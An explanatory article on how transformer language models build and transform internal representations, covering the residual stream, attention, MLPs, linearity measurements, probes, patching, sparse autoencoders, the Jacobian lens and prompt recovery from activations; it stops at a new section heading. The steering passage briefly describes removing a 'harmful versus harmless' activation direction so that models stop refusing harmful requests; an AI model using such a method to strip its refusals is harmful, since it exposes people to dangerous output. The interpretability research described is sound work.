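# How large language models transform and arrange their internal representations

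## How a transformer turns text into points and moves them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer converts each piece of its input into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. Dozens of layers then alter the list one after another, and a final calculation turns the result into a prediction.

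Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of 7,168 numbers fixes a point in a space of 7,168 dimensions. Distance and angle work in that space as they do on paper, even though nobody can picture it. Researchers can therefore ask geometric questions, such as whether the points for the days of the week fall on a line or around a circle.

These lists are the model's internal representations, or activations, and people study them because nobody designs them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to improve the model's predictions, which leaves developers with a working program they cannot read. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare trying to read it with reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code, and call the field mechanistic interpretability. The shapes found in activations depend on the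 arithmetic that produces them, which is short enough to write out almost in full.

### From a sentence to a row of vectors

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits a rare word into fragments. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a technical report on two large open-weight models, gives a vocabulary of 128K tokens.

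Every token has a row in a table of learned numbers, the embedding table. The model looks up this row and uses it as the token's starting vector. The length of the row is the model's width, d. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has a width of 7,168, so its table holds about 900 million numbers. The baseline model in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is more typical of research models, with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 65,664 tokens.

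The token "France" gets the same row wherever it stands in the sentence, so the row carries no information about word order. The original transformer supplied this information by adding a second vector to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the position number. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the coordinates for position i in pairs, sin(i/M^(2c/d)) and cos(i/M^(2c/d)), where M is around 10,000 and c numbers the pairs. Each pair rotates like a clock hand from one token to the next, and pairs with larger c rotate more slowly.

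According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, most later models use rotary embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE leaves the starting vector unchanged and rotates certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that grows with position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026, has no position embeddings in any layer, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A model without them can still represent token order, because each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. Yang and colleagues point out that when the text starts with a special marker, an even average over everything so far yields the value 1/i at position i, which encodes the position.

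### The residual stream

From here on each position has its own vector x, and every layer changes x by adding something to it. A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and in most current models its whole effect is

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Norm is a rescaling step. The attention block also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, whereas the MLP works on one position at a time. Each layer adds the outputs of both blocks, so a 24-layer model makes 48 additions to the starting vector. Some designs order the blocks slightly differently. In the Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, both blocks work in parallel from the same x (Balogh, 2026, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*).

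Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. It carries information but does no processing itself. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only way components in a standard transformer can pass information across layers and positions. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block subtracts it. These properties make the stream the natural place to take measurements.

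The stream also has no preferred axes. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. (Elhage and colleagues set aside the normalisation step here because its learned factors can be absorbed into neighbouring weights.) There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of x, such as number 512, to mean anything. Distances, angles and shapes are better to study because rotation doesn't change them.

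### Attention: moving information between positions

At the word "is", the model needs to know which country the sentence is about, and that information sits one word back, in the vector at "France". An attention block consists of several attention heads that fetch such information in parallel. Writing x for the vectors after normalisation, a head computes

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

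s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), summing over positions m up to i

output_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j, again over positions up to i

The W's are learned matrices, and d_head is the number of entries in the query vector q and the key vector k. The score s_ij is high when the query at position i lines up well with the key at position j. The softmax, the formula with the exponentials, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If there are only two positions, "France" with a score of 2 and "of" with a score of 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds up the value vectors v in those proportions, multiplies the sum by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at "is".

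Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separate things. Its query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what gets moved and in what form. If the weights a_ij are held fixed, a head applies the fixed matrix W_O W_V to each source vector and takes a weighted sum of the results. Each layer adds its heads' outputs together. The baseline of Zhao and colleagues has 32 heads per layer, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 has 128.

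### The MLP: computing at one position

The plain MLP, as in GPT-2, multiplies by a matrix, applies a simple function to each coordinate, and multiplies by another matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The activation function σ may be ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or the smoother GELU. Each coordinate after σ is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of x with its own row of W_in, which measures how far x points in that direction. It then adds its bias and applies σ, and the result sets how much of the neuron's column of W_out is added to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare this to a memory in which the rows of W_in detect patterns and the columns of W_out hold what to add when a pattern occurs. GPT-2 has four neurons for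 every dimension of the stream, and by Balogh's count, the MLP holds roughly two thirds of each layer's parameters.

Newer models mostly use a gated MLP:

MLP(x) = W_out ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so one function of x scales another. The gated MLP is called SwiGLU when σ(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GeGLU when σ is GELU. The choice between them hardly matters. When Zhao and colleagues tested a GeGLU model against their SwiGLU baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, the two scored the same within noise. A gated MLP has three matrices instead of the plain MLP's two, so designers usually make it narrower. Zhao and colleagues use 5,632 neurons for a width of 2,048, or 2.75 per dimension, which brings the parameter count close to that of a plain MLP with four neurons per dimension.

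Very large models split the MLP up further. In the larger DeepSeek-V4, each layer has 384 small gated MLPs, called experts, and a routing rule picks six of them for each token. Each layer also has one expert that every token uses. DeepSeek-AI calls this a mixture of experts.

### Normalisation and the final prediction

Both blocks receive a rescaled copy of x. The common method today, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, and the result before the learned factors is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. Ferrando and colleagues explain that subtracting the mean projects the point onto a flat slice of the space, and the division places it on a sphere of radius √d. A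 block thus receives the direction of x but not its length. The length still matters, because adding a vector of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

After the last layer the model normalises x once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how representations develop over depth, writes the whole step as

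p(next token) = softmax(W_U Norm(x))

Each score, or logit, is the dot product of the final vector with one token's row. If " Paris" scores 12 and " Lyon" scores 9, the model gives " Paris" about 20 times (e³) the probability of " Lyon". Software then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The practical purpose of moving the vectors is therefore to bring the one at the last position to a point where its dot products are largest for tokens that continue the text well.

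### Where the non-linearity enters

A function f is linear if f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y) for all vectors x and y and all numbers a and b. An affine map is a linear map plus a fixed vector. Multiplying by a weight matrix is linear, and so is adding to the residual stream. Only a few kinds of operation in a transformer are nonlinear.

In attention, the softmax is non-linear because it exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A head without softmax would still be non-linear, because the scores are products of two activations and multiply a third, which gives a cubic function of the input. In the MLP, the activation function is non-linear. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. A gate multiplies two functions of x, which is non-linear even without an activation function. Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on x, so doubling the input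 leaves the output unchanged. Mixture-of-experts models also choose which experts to use, and this choice can switch abruptly as x changes.

Take all of this away and depth buys nothing. Balogh does the algebra for the plain MLP. Without σ,

W_out (W_in x + b_in) + b_out = Ax + b, with A = W_out W_in and b = W_out b_in + b_out.

Adding the result to the stream gives (I + A)x + b, where I is the identity matrix. A second layer of the same kind, with its own A′ and b′, gives (I + A′)(I + A)x + (I + A′)b + b′, which is again one matrix and one fixed vector. Attention with frozen weights also has this form if the vectors of all positions are stacked into a single long vector, since a fixed weighted sum across positions is a matrix multiplication. Normalisation with a frozen divisor is affine too. Sixty-one such layers could therefore be replaced by a single matrix and a fixed vector. How far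 trained layers depart from this case has to be measured.

### Four points that no line can split

A small example shows why the bending is useful. No straight line can separate the points (0,1) and (1,0), whose coordinates differ, from (0,0) and (1,1), whose coordinates agree. Such a line would require numbers a, b and c for which a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c is above zero at the first two points and at or below zero at the other two. Adding the conditions for the first pair gives a + b + 2c > 0, but adding those for the second pair gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

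The points now get a third coordinate, which starts at zero, and an MLP with two neurons adds to it. The neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the MLP outputs the first value minus twice the second.

| Point | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The differing points are now one unit above the others, so the horizontal plane at height ½ separates the two pairs. The sum x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2, and the two neurons fold that range at 1 so that both ends land at the same height. An affine map could not have done this. Its third coordinate would be an affine function of x₁ and x₂, so any plane that separated the raised pairs would correspond to a line that separated the original ones, and no such line exists.

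Yang and colleagues show that a single MLP can compute any yes-or-no function of m binary inputs with 2^m neurons, one for each possible combination of inputs. Fewer neurons are often enough, as in the two-neuron example above. They also show that an MLP with n + 1 ReLU neurons can reproduce any continuous function of one number whose graph consists of n straight pieces. The block adds its output to the stream, so the original coordinates remain available alongside the new one.

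### When the stream is more than one sum

Some of the newest models have changed the plain addition itself. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel streams at each position, a scheme that goes by the name of hyper-connections. If the rows of X are the four streams and F is a block, the update is

X ← BX + C F(AX)

A blends the streams into one input for the block, C distributes the block's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek-AI found that training often became unstable with an unrestricted B, so it requires B's entries to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal. The model computes A, B and C partly from X, so even the path around the block is no longer linear.

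Kimi describes Kimi K3 as built on Attention Residuals instead. According to Zhao and colleagues, these replace the simple carrying-over of x with softmax attention over the outputs of earlier layers. The two approaches are closely related. *Depth Memory* (2026) also interprets hyper-connections as a memory across layers, with one vector acting as a query for reading and another as a key for writing.

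The benefit is not obvious at small scale. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and both scored below the ordinary stream. The averages across twelve benchmarks were 48.3% for the ordinary stream, 46.3% for hyper-connections and 42.2% for Attention Residuals. They did not tune the training recipe for each method, and their hyper-connections lacked DeepSeek's constraint, so the result is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. A more immediate problem for anyone studying activations is that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that they do not carry over directly.

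### Some geometry

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way; 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles; and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights have a strongly negative cosine similarity. Such a neuron responds to a direction and then subtracts along it, which may be how a model removes information from the stream.

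A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. In three dimensions, the vectors (a, b, 0) form a two-dimensional subspace, like the floor of a room. Projecting a point onto that floor means setting its third coordinate to zero. Attention heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads whose subspaces do not overlap can add to the same vector without interfering with each other.

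Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For the points (3,3), (−3,−3), (1,−1) and (−1,1), the squared distances from the centre sum to 36 along the diagonal through (1,1) and to 4 along the other diagonal. The first principal component is therefore the diagonal through (1,1), which accounts for 90% of the variance. Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to token embeddings and found them concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves room for later layers to store other information.

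PCA finds flat subspaces, but data can lie on curved shapes. The points (cos t, sin t) form a circle. Its intrinsic dimension is one because a single number, t, locates any point on it, but PCA gives two equally important components because the circle does not fit on a line. The helix (cos t, sin t, t) spans three dimensions and also has intrinsic dimension one. A surface, such as that of a globe, has intrinsic dimension two because locating a point on it takes two numbers, latitude and longitude. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents. Researchers call a curve or surface in activation space a feature manifold if nearby points on it represent nearby values of one concept, such as neighbouring dates.

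### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, fits a linear classifier to them, and tests it on new sentences. In the four-point example, a linear probe for whether the coordinates differ can classify at most three of the four points correctly before the MLP, but all four after it. The MLP makes the answer available to a linear probe without adding information, since the original pair of coordinates already determined the answer.

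A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. If every later layer in the example ignored the third coordinate, the probe would still score 100%, even though the coordinate had no effect. Ferrando and colleagues note that high probe accuracy establishes a correlation, and that a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself. One safeguard they describe is to train the same kind of probe on randomised labels for comparison.

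To find out what the model uses, one has to interfere with it. In patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activation from one run into the other, and watches the output. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with an MLP output whose transplant flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France". One can also patch a single direction u, of length one:

x_new = x − (x · u)u + (x′ · u)u

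where x′ comes from the other run. In the toy example, patching the third coordinate from the run on (0,1) into the run on (1,1) changes (1,1,0) to (1,1,1). If the output switches to "differ", later layers depend on that coordinate. There is a catch, which real experiments share: none of the four inputs ever produces the point (1,1,1), and a model's behaviour at places it never visits can mislead. Later components sometimes also compensate for the change and hide the effect.

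Steering changes a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest method is to add a multiple of a direction, x ← x + αu, where u is the direction and α is the strength. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. In another case, researchers took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and removed that direction from the output of every component, after which the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

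All of these tools need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties without being told what they are. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and they outnumber the dimensions of x because models may store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). A small example has three dictionary vectors of length one in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with the same three vectors as rows of the encoder and no biases. An activation two units long in the direction of the second vector has dot products −1, 2 and −1 with the three. ReLU leaves (0, 2, 0),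 and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly from the one nonzero entry.

An autoencoder does not reconstruct real activations this accurately. Ferrando and colleagues cite one study in which the autoencoder missed 1 to 15% of the variance, and another in which these errors changed the model's predictions much more than random noise did.

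## How far from linear each layer is

A transformer made only of affine layers would reduce to one matrix and one fixed vector. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how close trained models come to this. They recorded the residual stream before and after each layer of models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, then tested how well a single matrix per layer could predict the later vectors from the earlier ones. The scores were around 0.99 out of 1.

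To compute the score, let each row of X be a vector entering the layer and the same row of Y the vector leaving it. Subtract the mean from each set, scale each so that its squared entries sum to one, and take

score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where A ranges over all d × d matrices and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The score is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map explains.

Much of that 0.99 comes from the addition in the residual stream. Suppose a block adds an update u to its input x, where u is a tenth as long as x and no linear map of x predicts any part of u. If x has variance 1, then u has variance 0.01 and their sum has variance 1.01. The identity matrix, which just copies x, leaves 0.01 unexplained, so the layer scores 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.99, although nothing the block computed was linear. A fit to u alone would score 0. If u were half as long as x, the layer would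 score 0.80.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that blocks add vectors much shorter than the stream, and that the linearity score falls considerably once they subtract each block's input from its output, leaving only the update. They also found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear fit is close for most tokens but far off for a few. Fine-tuning raised the linearity score of the updates in all 28 combinations of model and task they tried, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

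### Fitting each MLP on its own

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoids the inflation by leaving the residual stream out of the fit. He ran Wikipedia text through three models with 12 layers and a width of 768, and recorded each MLP's inputs and outputs at 15,000 or more token positions. For each MLP, he solved for the affine map with the smallest squared error, then measured the share of variance it explained (R²) on held-out positions. Block numbers start at zero.

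| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity does not vary with depth in any simple way in this table. The activation function doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU and have the same width and depth, yet block 1 is 95% linear in one and 45% linear in the other. Training must determine how linear each MLP becomes. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp switched the text to *Moby-Dick* or to a book of mathematical puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

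The highest R² in the table, 0.996 for GPT-2's block 2, can mislead because R² weights each output coordinate by its variance, and a few coordinates in these models vary enormously. A single direction accounts for nearly all of the 0.996, while the median coordinate has an R² of just 0.16. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall R² of 0.92, but its median coordinate reaches 0.89 and the fit needs 376 directions, so it is much closer to linear in the ordinary sense. The uneven variances also make linear maps hard to train. On GPT-2's block 1, gradient descent had reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution gives 0.95, so stopping training at that point would have made the block look strongly non-linear.

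A gated MLP multiplies two functions of its input, so the part of its output that a linear map misses might be multiplicative. To test this, Whipp added a bilinear term, built from 16 products of pairs of input projections, to the best linear map. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was also unrelated to how much the linear map had left unexplained. Sixteen products are few compared with the 3,072 neurons in one of these MLPs, so the experiment rules out a very simple multiplicative remainder but not more elaborate ones.

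### What it costs to replace an MLP with a matrix

Replacing an MLP with a linear map can make a model's predictions much worse even when the map fits the MLP's output well. The effect is usually measured with perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When Whipp replaced block 0 of llama-160m with its best linear map, perplexity rose by 76 from about 41, despite an R² of 0.96. In GPT-2, the linear map fit block 0 less well, but perplexity rose by only 2.6. Some models are evidently very sensitive to small errors early in the residual stream.

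Balogh ran the same kind of replacement, one MLP at a time, on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the increase in perplexity, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% (8) | +12.3% (23) |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% (5) | +3.7% (31) |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% (5) | +117.9% (2) |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% (12) | +28.6% (6) |
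| Pythia-1B | +7.4% (6) | +31.7% (2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% (10) | +513.2% (0) |

He tested every layer only in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, so the rows for other models may miss their most and least linear layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the middle layers are closer to linear than the early and late layers.

The increase in loss from using the matrix also varies widely between tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. Balogh first suspected that certain words need the non-linearity, and listed 221 tokens that seemed to. Of the 149 he found again in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still qualified, and 40 had a lower loss with the matrix. The correlation between tokens' loss increases in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and on fiction it was slightly negative.

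This is strong evidence against token identity. The evidence for Balogh's positive conclusion, that context decides, is weaker. He trained classifiers to pick out the positions that could use the matrix, and one that received only the contextual part of the activation (the activation minus the token's embedding) did as well as one that received the full activation. But even at layer 23, the most favourable of the three layers he compared, both ranked a random pair of positions correctly only about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that received only the token embedding and 50% for guessing.

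Linear replacements that each do little damage alone can do a lot of damage together. Replacing twelve middle MLPs of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. Balogh got better results by fine-tuning after replacement, and argues that the MLPs in four of the layers had been harmful. That is hard to accept, because fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 14.8% in the unmodified model but by only 13.5% with those four MLPs fully replaced. A version that used learned gates to mix each MLP with its linear replacement did better than the fine-tuned unmodified model, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. Balogh also made no comparison with pruning, so some layers may tolerate linear replacement because their MLPs contribute little.

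All these models are small by current standards, and the hints about the effect of scale conflict. Within the Pythia family, Balogh's median penalty falls as the models grow. Whipp's check on two blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, gave an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, far below anything in his main survey. Yet replacing those blocks raised perplexity by just 3 to 5 points from about 20. He treats this check as a rough indication. The scores of Razzhigaev and colleagues extend to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the inflated version is a poor measure of the blocks themselves. Applying any of these percentages to a model with a trillion parameters would be a guess.

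### One layer, three linear descriptions

So far, "linear approximation" has meant the matrix that best fits a large sample of activations. Researchers also use the term for two other matrices, and the three can differ a lot. Below, w(h) is what a layer adds to the stream when its input is h.

- The global fit is the matrix that predicts w from h with the smallest squared error across the sample, A = Cov(w, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.
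- The Jacobian at one input, J(h) = ∂w/∂h, gives the effect of a tiny push to that particular h.
- The average Jacobian is the mean of J(h) over the sample.

A one-dimensional example shows how the global linear fit can differ from the average Jacobian. The function w = h³ has slope 3h², so its Jacobian is 0 at h = 0, 3 at h = ±1 and 12 at h = 2. If h only takes the values 1 and −1, equally often, then h³ equals h at every point that occurs, and the global fit is a line of slope 1 with no error. The average Jacobian is 3, because the derivative depends on how the function behaves right next to those points, which the regression ignores.

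If h instead follows a Gaussian distribution with the same mean of 0 and variance of 1, the slope of the global fit and the average Jacobian are both 3, and the fit explains 60% of the variance. By Stein's lemma, the slope and the average Jacobian are equal for any reasonably smooth function when the inputs are Gaussian.

Real activations are not Gaussian. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared the two matrices in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Treating each matrix as one long vector, he found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between them. When he fed the layers synthetic Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the similarity rose to 0.98, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the shape of the distribution. Someone who fits a matrix by regression and someone who averages derivatives may therefore give quite different descriptions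 of the same layer that can both be correct.

### An exact linear map for one prompt

It is also possible to write a model's output as a linear function of its input with practically no error, provided the matrix may change with every prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by freezing the non-linear parts at the values they take on a given prompt. He holds the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation and the activated half of each gated MLP constant. What remains is linear, because the models he uses have no bias vectors, and the final vector becomes

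y = M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + … + M_k x_k

where the x's are the token embeddings and every M depends on the whole prompt. The formula reproduced the outputs of models from six families to about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. He applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, in compressed form.

These matrices differ from the ordinary Jacobian. For example, the activation function z · sigmoid(z) equals 0.73 at z = 1. Freezing the sigmoid there replaces the function with multiplication by 0.73, which gives the correct value at z = 1. The derivative there is 0.93, so multiplying by it gives too large a value. The frozen rule is wrong at other inputs, such as z = 2, where it gives 1.46 instead of 1.76. The difference from the Jacobian is larger for normalisation. Lengthening x does not change the normalised vector, so multiplying x by the ordinary Jacobian gives zero, whereas freezing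 the divisor reproduces the output.

An exact match alone proves little about the model, because the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) sends any nonzero input x to any chosen output y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix stretches them, shows that a few directions dominate. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B correspond to tokens such as "bridge", "Marin" and "Oakland". Golden notes that the matrices are "extremely different" for nearby inputs, so they describe one run of the model and give no general rule for a layer.

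### The Jacobian lens

The average Jacobian has become the basis of a tool for reading activations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They wanted to know which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

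J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they skip all the remaining layers and calculate softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h)), which ranks the whole vocabulary. They average because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to express a concept with the particular use that prompt makes of it.

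Two older tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, have the same form. The logit lens replaces J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which in effect assumes that directions mean the same thing at every depth. The tuned lens uses an affine map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to solve in steps, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars", and then the answer "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and the logit lens produced fragments until past the halfway point.

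Gurnee and colleagues then tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate step they knew in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concept more reliably than the other two on every set. On the multi-step prompts, removing the direction it gives for that concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the others. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers regard as a sign that it works as intended. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers cannot tell whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or one average matrix is too crude that far from the output.

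The average Jacobian J_ℓ is the right one for finding the direction in which a small push has the largest average effect on a token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a 2026 comparison of language and vision models, points this out and writes the lens direction for token t as J_ℓᵀu_t, where u_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix with the learned factors of the last normalisation folded in. In each context, a small push d changes u_t's dot product with the final vector by u_t · Jd, where J is the Jacobian for that context. The average change over contexts is u_t · J_ℓd, which is largest, for a push of fixed length, when d points along J_ℓᵀu_t. The argument holds only for pushes small enough that curvature does not matter.

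The average J_ℓ also depends on the text used to compute it, as Elie cautions in *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that an AI agent ran almost autonomously. The experiments split the average by distance in six open models. At most a quarter of a push's immediate effect reached even the next token, so the average over later positions combines quite unequal effects.

It is unclear how well the Jacobian lens works on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where its one win was by a rank of 220 to 221. The choice of test matters, though, because the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in Anthropic's own comparison. Even where the lens works, it identifies what a layer represents but, as *A review of Anthropic's global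 workspace paper* observes, reveals little about how the model computed it.

### Different prompts, different points

Non-linear steps can destroy information. Normalisation discards a vector's length, and ReLU discards how negative a number was. Even so, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in an idealised transformer, the probability that any two different prompts produce the same final vector at the last position is zero. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

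The theorem covers models that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must be random draws from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each component must also be real-analytic, meaning it equals a power series near every point. GELU, the sigmoid and softmax meet this condition, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero, and neither does a routing rule that switches abruptly between experts.

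For the proof, fix two different prompts and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has weights θ. D is analytic, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The first case is excluded if at least one setting of the weights separates the prompts, such as one that makes an attention head copy the token at the first position where the prompts differ. Random weights therefore have probability zero of giving D = 0. Since there are only finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once. The proof also shows that training has probability zero of moving the weights to a point where D = 0, because a gradient step cannot compress a region with volume into one without volume, except from starting points that themselves have probability zero.

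Normalisation does not invalidate this argument. It merges whole lines of vectors, but the prompts occupy only finitely many isolated points, and no two of them need lie on the same line. Someone could still create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other would change nothing.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs in each of six models, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion further pairs, again without finding a collision. Rounding the weights to 4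 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It tries candidate first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without a mistake, in 28 seconds on average. Anyone who stores such activations is in effect storing the user's text. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but recovering the prompt from it efficiently is an open problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem, with a small change to the proof, from the last vector to the model's next-token probabilities.

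The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector with 7,168 coordinates of 16 bits each has at most 2^114,688 possible values. A vocabulary of 128K tokens provides about 17 bits per token, so there are more 7,000-token prompts than vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector. The tests show that such collisions are rare among texts people actually write.

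A larger limitation is that the theorem doesn't show that the model can use the information. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure cannot be due to missing information. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem applies equally to an untrained model with random weights. It also guarantees no minimum distance between activations, so the difference between two prompts may be too small or too complicated for any later layer to use. In the earlier four-point example, all four inputs were distinct before the MLP, but no linear probe could identify the ones whose coordinates agreed.

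## The shape of the whole cloud of points from layer to layer

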